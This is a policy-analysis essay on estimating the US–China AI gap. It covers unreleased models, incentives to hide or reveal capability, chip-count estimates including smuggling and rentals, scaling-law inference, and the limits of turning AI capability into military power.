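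Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing them. Tests of the public Kimi K3.1 Pro will therefore tend to understate what Moonshot can do in a cyber attack, just as tests of the public Astra understate what OpenAI can do. This could lead to one of the hypothetical scenarios in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, in which a Chinese model as powerful as Mythos stays inside laboratories and ministries and the rest of the world hears only rumours about it.

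Chinese developers' own estimates do not settle how large the gap is. DeepSeek put its lag at three to six months, but it knows no more than other outsiders about American companies' unreleased models, so its figure is an estimate of the gap between public models.

On balance, the evidence from late 2026 suggests that the real American lead is larger than the public one. American companies are known to hold stronger models than they have released, one of them has accelerated, and Chinese companies still release quickly. But most of this evidence comes from American employees who talked to reporters and American companies that gave METR access. Similar hidden models in China could well have left no public trace.

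### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

A government that wants something from a rival has reason to look stronger than it is. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, explains that states misrepresent their strength in peacetime to get better terms, so they also suspect that the threats they hear are empty. Looking strong may deter an attack. It also attracts allies, because governments tend to side with likely winners, as Holmes (2020) notes in *Article Review 145*. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on the upper deck, where everyone could see them. American ships were better but looked unimpressive because they kept their missiles inside the hull.

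Hiding strength has advantages too. A rival that does not know about a model can neither sabotage it nor prepare countermeasures, and it has less reason to tighten export controls. Chinese developers want Nvidia's chips, so they may benefit if Washington thinks they are well behind. DeepSeek may be honest in saying that it lags, but saying so probably did the company little harm. American companies that favor export controls can have the opposite interest, since they have some reason to stress how close their Chinese rivals are, whether or not they are right. In an essay about how the competition might stand in 2028, Anthropic wrote that Chinese laboratories were "not far behind" in model intelligence, and argued against making it easier for them to catch up.

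Most public signals about AI come from companies whose intended audience is customers and investors. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to persuade investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. A foreign government could easily mistake a sales pitch for a signal from Washington, or think a company was deliberately hiding a model when safety testing had delayed its release.

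The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long have studied how states handle military capabilities that work only while they stay secret. Their *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) introduces the problem through the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks, but has not yet announced it. A state cannot deter a rival with a weapon the rival doesn't know about, but if it reveals a secret capability, the rival may find a way to counter it.

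Most earlier research held that states have little incentive to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), argue that a long peacetime competition can change the calculation, because a state may gain more from impressing its rival for years than it would lose in a war that might never come. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability under two conditions:

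1. The capability can be duplicated, so the state still has another way to do the job if disclosure spoils the first.
2. It is doubtful that the adversary could respond with effective countermeasures.

Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. If the United States showed that it could find the submarines, Moscow might doubt its own deterrent, but it would also have a reason to protect the submarines better. The Soviet Union eventually kept them in defended waters near home. Holmes attributes this partly to better Western tracking and partly to longer-range missiles, which could reach their targets from there.

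Lindsay applies part of this reasoning to AI. Many plans for military AI rely on speed, stealth and surprise, and a state that reveals such a capability to threaten a rival also helps the rival prepare. Cyber operations are the clearest case, since they exploit hidden flaws that a defender can fix once it knows of them. Lindsay concludes that if AI makes a state stronger without reducing uncertainty about its strength, deterrence is more likely to fail. The paper does not address the first condition, whether a military AI capability could be replaced after disclosure.

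States can also disclose a capability without disclosing how it works. Holmes suggests showing that a navy can hit ships at a certain range while keeping the technical data secret. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* examines American programmes such as the B-2 stealth bomber as cases of choosing what to reveal. Anthropic did much the same with the METR assessment, although it was not trying to deter anyone. It let METR publish the rate of progress but removed the explanation. McCandlish's worry about a roadmap concerns imitation rather than countermeasures, because a rival that learns how an AI result was achieved may be able to reproduce it. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) discusses the risk of imitation in an exchange with Green and Long.

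### What spies, staff and publications reveal

Concealment matters less if a rival has spies in the right place, as Delaney points out. Governments also have sources that require no spying.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission finds that Chinese laboratories, with some exceptions, have openly published the details of their models. American companies are more guarded. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic attributes the unusually large jump in ability at Mythos Preview to human research but says it cannot publish the details. Washington can therefore learn more about Chinese methods from publications than Beijing can about American ones.

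People who change jobs take knowledge with them. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work at OpenAI. But such moves are fairly rare. Qian cites research finding that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as their American rivals and have fewer chips for experiments. One well-placed person can still explain a lot about how a company works, but that knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave.

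Beijing has already learned from leaks that Anthropic and OpenAI hold much stronger models than they sell, but not how many months ahead those models are. Heavy use of the public models does not reveal the size of that lead. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Queries on that scale could show in detail what the released model could do, but nothing about the unreleased ones.

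A spy inside the company could learn much more, including which models exist, when their training ended, how they score on internal tests and what the company plans next. That would be enough to fill in one of the delays in the formula. But a spy could steal only the estimates the company has, and those may be uncertain. METR had 11 weeks of cooperation, extensive data and frequent meetings with two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about the subject, and its estimate of the acceleration still ranged from 1.3 to 3. Much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it. The company also said that its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in its models, which made it less confident in its assessment of Model 2. One source in one company would also miss what other developers and the armed forces are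 doing.

A government that stole the model's weights could remove the safeguards and test the model on military tasks. If its testers were good at getting the most out of the model, it would learn what the model could do on the day of the theft. It would not learn from the weights how the developer trained the model, how far along the next model was or how many copies the rival could run. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies run their systems with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do, and so can do far more with the same model.

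Stealing the leader's best model also reduces a follower's lag in model quality to whatever progress the leader has made since the theft. If the leader does not discover the theft, it will go on believing in a lead that it no longer has.

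## Counting a rival's chips and inferring capability from them

A government that cannot see its rival's models can try to count the chips that run them. Chips are physical goods, so companies report how many they sell, customs officers record shipments, and a large cluster needs a big building and a lot of electricity. Analysts who know roughly how much compute a rival has can try to infer how good a model it could train. American researchers have done this most thoroughly for China, and their 2026 estimates contain large errors in both the counting and the inference.

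### Adding up China's compute

Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. To convert another chip, they divide its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The older A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the spring of 2026, adds up four sources of chips.

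| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips come mostly from company filings and sales reports. No such records exist for smuggled and rented chips, so ChinaTalk ran a Monte Carlo simulation for each. Each simulation picked a random value for every uncertain input, calculated the total, and repeated this 200,000 times. The spread of the totals gives the range of the estimate.

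Rented chips add the most uncertainty, with a range 1.2 million H100 equivalents wide. The range for smuggled chips is almost as wide, although their central estimate is less than half that for rented chips. Legal imports add little uncertainty, since their range is only 175,000 wide.

The low and high ends of ChinaTalk's overall range are very close to the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. The true total would reach either extreme only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel out, and the range shrinks to roughly 2.2 to 4 million. However, the count leaves out chips that have burned out and assumes that the rest perform as advertised, so the wider range may be prudent.

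A second article in ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's developers would need to train their models and serve their customers, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors worked separately and compared results only at the end. But the second author calls this demand-side method less precise and more reliant on guesswork, and the first would be shocked if the total were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude. Two estimates this uncertain could easily agree by chance.

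A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. An H100 performs about one petaflop at 16-bit precision and two at 8-bit, so the official figure could mean about 1.6 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit operations, or half that if it refers to 8-bit. ChinaTalk's total without the rented chips is 1.8 million H100e.

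ChinaTalk compares its total for China with a worldwide stock of about 20 million H100e, which gives China about a seventh. Five American companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, and Google alone has about 5 million H100e. The five therefore have at least five times as much compute as China on ChinaTalk's central estimate, and from about three to nearly eight times as much across its range. Some chips are counted on both sides, because one of the five, Oracle, is involved in a large cluster in Malaysia that ByteDance uses.

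Whether to count the rented chips depends on what the estimate is for. They can help a Chinese company train a model in peacetime, but their owners could cut off access in a crisis.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of the compute located in China at the central estimate, and more than half at the top of the range.

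Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100e went missing or were bound for China illegally. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that total, one involving employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI lowers the total to account for errors in the allegations and chips that never arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling.

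Estimating total smuggling from the detected amount is the weakest step. If investigators detect 80 per cent of smuggling, the true total is only a quarter higher than the known total, but if they detect 10 per cent, it is ten times as high. Epoch AI's range for the detection rate includes both figures. Its central value of 25 per cent draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling.

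The other route starts with the sellers inside China, where selling smuggled chips is legal. Reporters for American newspapers found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of sellers by the number each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000 chips. This route gives an estimate of 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the diversion route. The two estimates should agree, since every smuggled chip has to be both diverted from the legal supply chain and sold. Their ranges do overlap, but ranges this wide would probably overlap anyway.

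One new case can change these estimates considerably. In ChinaTalk's simulation, the estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case. The additional chips were already in China, but American analysts had missed them.

Estimates of computing power also depend on assumptions about the type of chip. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from under 20,000 to nearly 800,000. ChinaTalk counted each chip as one H100 equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI converts the same estimate to 103,000 H100e, because about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older A100s.

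Customs records offer a partial check on chip counts. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but two countries' trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as recording goods in transit differently.

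### Rented chips and the autumn of 2026

ChinaTalk estimated how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad by starting with known projects by ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, adding data centres elsewhere, and multiplying the result to allow for undiscovered ones. It asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would say.

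Analysts also disagree about whether Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk thinks they probably cannot, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader replied that distance should not be a major obstacle, and that China's own restrictions on exporting user data are probably a bigger one. If the reader is right, much of the largest component is available for training frontier models.

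In the spring of 2026, American rules still generally allowed this kind of rental. The Commerce Department tightened them in the autumn, after the Megaspeed affair embarrassed Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reports that data centres in Asia now have more capacity than they can rent out. This is fairly good evidence that Chinese customers have lost access to some chips, but it doesn't show how many. If all foreign rental had ended, ChinaTalk's total would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e. An intelligence agency still using the spring figure in December could be overestimating China's compute by about half.

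Replacing the lost chips at home would be slow. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 petaflops at 4-bit precision and Nvidia's Rubin performs 50, so matching one Rubin on that measure would take 25 of Huawei's chips.

### Huawei's output and the problem of conversion

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count, with about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 newer 910Cs. Its output has grown quickly. In 2024 it reportedly made 200,000 910Bs, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

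Forecasts of Huawei's output depend on which part of the production process the analyst examines. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* looks at processor manufacturing and estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced silicon wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If all that capacity went to Huawei's Ascend processors, China could make tens of millions a year. Epoch AI looks at high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that each AI chip needs alongside its processor. Huawei is short of this memory, and Epoch AI expects the company to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

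Both estimates could be right, because an AI chip needs memory as well as a processor. A government that watched only the processor factories would greatly overestimate China's output of AI chips.

Even an exact count of chips would have to be converted into H100 equivalents (H100e), and estimates of the conversion rate differ. ChinaTalk's figures count each Huawei 910C as 77 per cent of an H100, but DeepSeek researchers found that it performs only 60 per cent as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. At that rate, Huawei's 650,000 chips would equal 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000. Huawei's later 950PR reportedly performs 2.8 times as well as Nvidia's H20. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* notes that nobody can verify this, because the H20 does not natively support the 4-bit format used for the comparison.

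How much capability a chip count implies also depends on what the chips are used for. Training is mostly arithmetic, but the speed of running a finished model often depends on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* explains that Nvidia's advantage is greatest in training and that Huawei is more competitive when memory is the limit.

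Estimates of China's total computing power depend heavily on which aspect of chip performance they measure. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with little arithmetic power but a lot of memory bandwidth, and sold almost 1.5 million of them there. These add only 224,000 H100 equivalents to ChinaTalk's total, although ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running models. If each H20 counted as one H100 for that purpose, China's total would rise from 2.8 million to 4.1 million H100 equivalents, a bigger change than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggled chips.

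### Buildings and electricity

Analysts can also work from data centres, which is useful when they have no sales records. Satellite images show the size of a site and its cooling equipment and electrical substations, which suggest how much power it can use. The number of chips then follows from a division:

number of chips ≈ power available / power per chip, including cooling

For example, a site with 140 megawatts could run about 100,000 chips if each needed 1.4 kilowatts in total, but an analyst would still have to find out which chips are inside. Nvidia says its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous Blackwell generation, so an upgrade could give the same building more than five times the compute without changing its exterior. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable systems, so an analyst who assumed a Huawei site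 used Nvidia chips would overestimate what it could do.

Knowing how much computing power a rival has also reveals little about how the rival will use it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service.

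Totals also don't show how owners divide up their chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and another that 44 per cent of its compute went to running models for users. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, equivalent to some 8,000 H100s. China's estimated stock is about 350 times that H100 figure, so its total number of chips hardly limits its ability to train a model like GPT-4. Training the largest new models depends more on whether one developer can gather enough chips in one place and spare them for months.

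### What a scaling law predicts

Suppose that analysts somehow knew exactly how much compute a rival had used to train a model. They could use a scaling law to estimate the result. A simple version is

L = E + aC^(−b)

- L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better.
- E is the floor, the error that would remain however much compute the developer used, because text is partly unpredictable.
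- C is the compute used in training.
- a sets the size of the avoidable error, and b sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Researchers estimate both by training models of different sizes.

The formula implies strongly diminishing returns. If b is 0.15, ten times as much compute cuts the avoidable error by 29 per cent, and halving the error takes about a hundred times as much compute. A developer with a fifth of its rival's compute would have an avoidable error only 27 per cent higher.

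But this formula predicts error on text, not skill at planning an operation or breaking into a network. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and recent models below 0.8. Breakthroughs in mathematics began at about 0.76. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI also doesn't know the value of E, the floor on loss, for its data. Close to that floor, small reductions in loss could bring large gains in ability.

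Developers train models further after pretraining, the first stage. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever worked. Pretraining loss does not depend on this later training, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in a reply to OpenAI, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

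| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. That gap is about a year and a half of progress at the rate Epoch AI measured on its own index, 14 points a year. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both reasoning models, so an intelligence agency that had only the loss figures would rank the four in the wrong order.

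### Effective compute, and what an error is worth in months

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Effective compute takes account of this:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a developer doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, its existing chips can do what twice as many could do before. An outsider therefore has to estimate how efficient a rival's algorithms are as well as how many chips it has.

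An illustration shows how the errors combine. Suppose the frontier developers' compute grows fourfold each year and their algorithmic efficiency threefold, so their effective compute grows twelvefold. Suppose also that analysts can say only that a rival's compute lies somewhere within a fourfold range. The width of that range in time is

months of uncertainty = 12 × ln(ratio of high to low estimate) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

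For a fourfold range, this gives 12 × ln 4 / ln 12, or about seven months. A threefold uncertainty about the rival's algorithms adds about five months. If both are uncertain, the best and worst cases are a year apart.

The full year applies only if both errors go in the same direction. If they are unrelated, they will often partly cancel, and the typical combined uncertainty is closer to eight or nine months. The errors may also tend to go in opposite directions, since a developer with few chips has to work harder on efficiency.

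The result depends heavily on the growth rates, and researchers disagree about them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by a factor of ten or more. It warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, those gains multiplied efficiency by about 1.9 each year. The experiments were small and covered only public methods, so companies with secret methods may have done better.

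| Assumed yearly growth | Growth in effective compute | Fourfold uncertainty about compute | Threefold uncertainty about algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 4 times, algorithms 3 times | 12 times | 6.7 months | 5.3 months |
| Compute 4 times, algorithms 1.9 times | 7.6 times | 8.2 months | 6.5 months |
| Compute 4 times, algorithms 10 times | 40 times | 4.5 months | 3.6 months |
| Compute flat, algorithms 3 times | 3 times | 15.1 months | 12 months |

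The last row is more plausible than it looks. Epoch AI estimated in Transformer that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he thought outsiders had generally overestimated the models' training compute. He added that compute tracks the frontier less closely than people expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. If outsiders misjudged the training compute of a heavily studied American company, they have probably done no better with DeepSeek or Moonshot.

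The high end of ChinaTalk's 90 per cent range for China's total compute is 2.7 times the low end, which is narrower than a fourfold range. In the illustration's first case, that corresponds to just under five months. The algorithms could easily be more uncertain than the chips. An agency that had good information about a rival's methods a year ago, but does not know whether they have since improved twofold or tenfold, faces a fivefold uncertainty, equivalent to nearly eight months.

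Most tests of released models put China four to eight months behind, and a chip count can hardly narrow that range. It is more useful for setting rough limits on what hidden models can do and for estimating how many copies of a model a rival could run.

### The pretraining record of 2026

An analyst who uses a scaling law assumes that the relation between compute and loss is stable. OpenAI's record gives reason to doubt this. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the losses of 13 OpenAI models for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

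If compute grows by the same factor every year and a and b stay fixed, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by less each year as it approaches the floor. The loss of OpenAI's models instead fell faster, which means that OpenAI sharply increased its training compute, improved its methods or data, or did some combination of these. An outsider who had fitted the formula to the earlier models would have badly underestimated the later ones.

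Observers disagree about what caused the acceleration. OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum writer, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. That fits the record well, since the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If OpenAI was catching up, the recent pace may not last. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it.

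The size of the break is uncertain too. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now estimates a speed-up of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear.

Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own index shows a matching break. Researchers at METR suggest, as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use the extra text they produce while working through a problem. Improving that skill can raise test scores while the loss barely changes, as happened with o1 and o3. OpenAI's earlier models may have gained mainly from longer reasoning and its recent ones mainly from pretraining, so overall ability would have risen more steadily than the loss fell. A rival that had only OpenAI's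 loss curve might conclude that American AI had begun to improve seven times as fast, which the capability scores do not support.

That rival also couldn't simply compare the curve with its own, because losses depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into pieces. Microsoft could report that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, only because OpenAI let Microsoft use the same data and both companies divide text in the same way.

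### How a compute lead can grow or fade

The scaling law leaves out the compute a developer uses after training. A reasoning model does better on many problems when it can work on them for longer, which takes more compute. Two states with identical models could therefore get quite different results if one has enough chips to run its model for hours on each problem and the other only for minutes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

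A developer can also use its models for AI research. Better algorithms make all its chips more productive, including the ones running the research, so a lead can compound. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this has started there. Pachocki writes that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's newest models, and that as soon as 2027 it could conceivably produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining like the recent one in mathematics.

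Suppose two states have equally good algorithms, but one has twice as much compute. If the follower's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it is a little over three months behind. Now suppose the leader uses its extra chips to automate research, so its algorithms become 4.5 times as efficient each year while the follower's become three times as efficient. The leader will have three times as much effective compute as the follower after one year and 4.5 times as much after two. The follower will then be more than seven months behind, but an analyst who only counted chips would miss that the gap had grown, because the ratio of chips would be the same.

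Several things could prevent this. Pretraining research relies on experiments, which take time and compute, and an AI doing this research may have to wait for results much as a human does. Diminishing returns also limit how much extra chips improve capability. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability needs a multiple of the compute used for the last. American developers could therefore give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than one might expect.

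The follower can also use what the leader has already learned. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after cyclists who ride close behind a leader to save effort. Chinese developers can copy proven methods, buy similar training material more cheaply and learn from the leader's models through distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. Drafting works best on what the leader releases or publishes, so a leader that used its best models only internally could pull further ahead.

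Drafting, or borrowing from the leader's work, also makes it unreliable to infer capability from chips. In the first case of the illustration, a fivefold difference in compute with equal algorithms would put the follower nearly eight months behind. China's actual lag is close to that, but the match is little evidence that the inference works. The follower's algorithms may be worse, with borrowing making up the difference, and a chip count doesn't measure algorithms or borrowing.

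### The DeepSeek-R1 surprise

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. Many American observers had assumed that export controls would keep Chinese developers further behind. According to AI Frontiers, R1 shocked financial markets, the technology industry and possibly American intelligence agencies. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they had been surprised, which suggests, according to The Cipher Brief, that the intelligence agencies had not warned them.

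AI Frontiers uses the case to argue that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, and that governments should also watch for new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of using data. DeepSeek's developers credited much of their success to better algorithms. Officials say they were surprised, but that does not prove every intelligence analyst was. DeepSeek had published a detailed paper in December 2024 on V3, the model from which it built R1, so anyone following its work closely had a month's notice.

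The dispute over DeepSeek's chips began almost at once. In its V3 paper, DeepSeek reported that the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people repeated it as the full cost of R1. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, a chip that American companies could not legally sell to China. DeepSeek mentioned only H800s, which Nvidia had sold there legally until October 2023.

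One number is about 24 times the other, a gap of about 15 months in the twelvefold illustration, but they measure different things. A company could own 50,000 chips, use 2,048 of them for one training run and spend far more on staff, failed experiments and other models than on the run itself. The smaller cluster required no smuggling, since by ChinaTalk's count Chinese customers had legally bought more than 116,000 H800s, and DeepSeek's 2,048 were less than 2 per cent of them.

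What a government should correct depends on which explanation is right. If Wang was right, observers underrated DeepSeek partly because they did not know how many chips it had, and better information about smuggling would have helped. If DeepSeek's account was complete, its hardware was already known, and observers were wrong to assume that a company with so few good chips could not build such a model. In that case, a government could learn to count a rival's chips much more accurately and still be surprised by another model like R1.

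## From AI capability to the chance of winning a war

Even if the United States and China knew exactly how good each other's AI models were, they could still disagree about who would win a war. Armed forces fight with weapons, supplies and trained people, and a better model helps only as far as it makes these more effective.

"Input theory" is Lindsay's name for the belief that better data, chips and algorithms lead directly to more military power. He finds it plausible but incomplete. Rifles and aircraft changed war only after armed forces had rebuilt their doctrine and arms industries around them. Some countries never managed this, and some that did still lost their wars. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but did not win decisively in any of those wars.

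CNAS lists five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China, and new military capabilities are only one of them. The others are economic growth, influence over information, knock-on political effects, and loss of control over the AI, which could weaken the state that built it.

### From a better model to a stronger army

Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that commercial AI does best where data is plentiful and the goal is clear. War provides little good data, because wars are rare, each differs from the last, and the enemy hides or falsifies what it can. Deciding how to act on a prediction also depends on what one wants to achieve. Commanders and politicians often disagree about what they want from a war, and a model can't settle that for them. Lindsay therefore expects AI to help most with the parts of military work that resemble civilian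 work, such as logistics and administration.

The AI systems of 2026 do more than the prediction tools Lindsay had in mind. In the Iran war, American forces used Maven, a targeting and command system from Palantir that incorporates Anthropic's model Claude. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports that Maven suggested and ranked hundreds of targets, recommended weapons based on remaining stocks, and assessed the legal grounds for each strike. Some of this is close to what Lindsay calls judgment. But GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* reports that a human still made the final decision. In the same piece, the analyst Scott Bade says that most military use of AI is still bureaucratic and operational, as Lindsay would expect.

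AI also speeds up some stages of an operation more than others. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credits it with cutting the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. If the whole process, from spotting a target to hitting it, used to take three hours, including 25 minutes for this step, removing the step would shorten the process by 14 per cent. A model ten times faster would save almost nothing more, because the step already takes only seconds and the aircraft still has to fly to the target.

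Armed forces may have to reorganise before they gain much from AI. During the American Civil War, leading Union generals distrusted repeating rifles, already a mature technology, and probably weakened their own army by adopting them late. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses this case and concludes that leading in a technology matters less than adopting it effectively. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, suggests that American forces should use AI for mass, deception, decentralised command and resistance to cyber attack. That might require them to change important parts of how they traditionally operate.

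A state also has to build the weapons that AI helps it design. James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, imagines that AGI produces a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work. The state would still need factories and production processes, and it would have to make thousands of small decisions over which people and organisations have conflicting preferences. Fearon suspects that the greatest military gain may go to whichever state uses AI to make its arms industry radically more efficient, and that this depends more on government and society than on AI.

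The enemy also adapts. Weisiger (2025) observes in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that both sides in Ukraine responded to the growing importance of drones by investing in jammers and plain netting. Any system that gives one side a clear advantage becomes the other side's main target, and few systems survive for long under modern firepower. An army that relied on AI would constantly need to replace destroyed systems, so the speed of its factories would limit what its software could achieve.

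The value of a weapon can therefore differ greatly from one war to another. Fearon credits the early use of drones with helping an attacker, Azerbaijan, to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and a defender, Ukraine, to hold up the Russian advance. An analyst who knew only how good the drones were could not have predicted both results.

### The test in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days, an average of about 320 a day after the first. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that after nearly nine months, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and few oil tankers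 were risking the Strait of Hormuz. The supreme leader had been killed on the first day, and his son now led the country.

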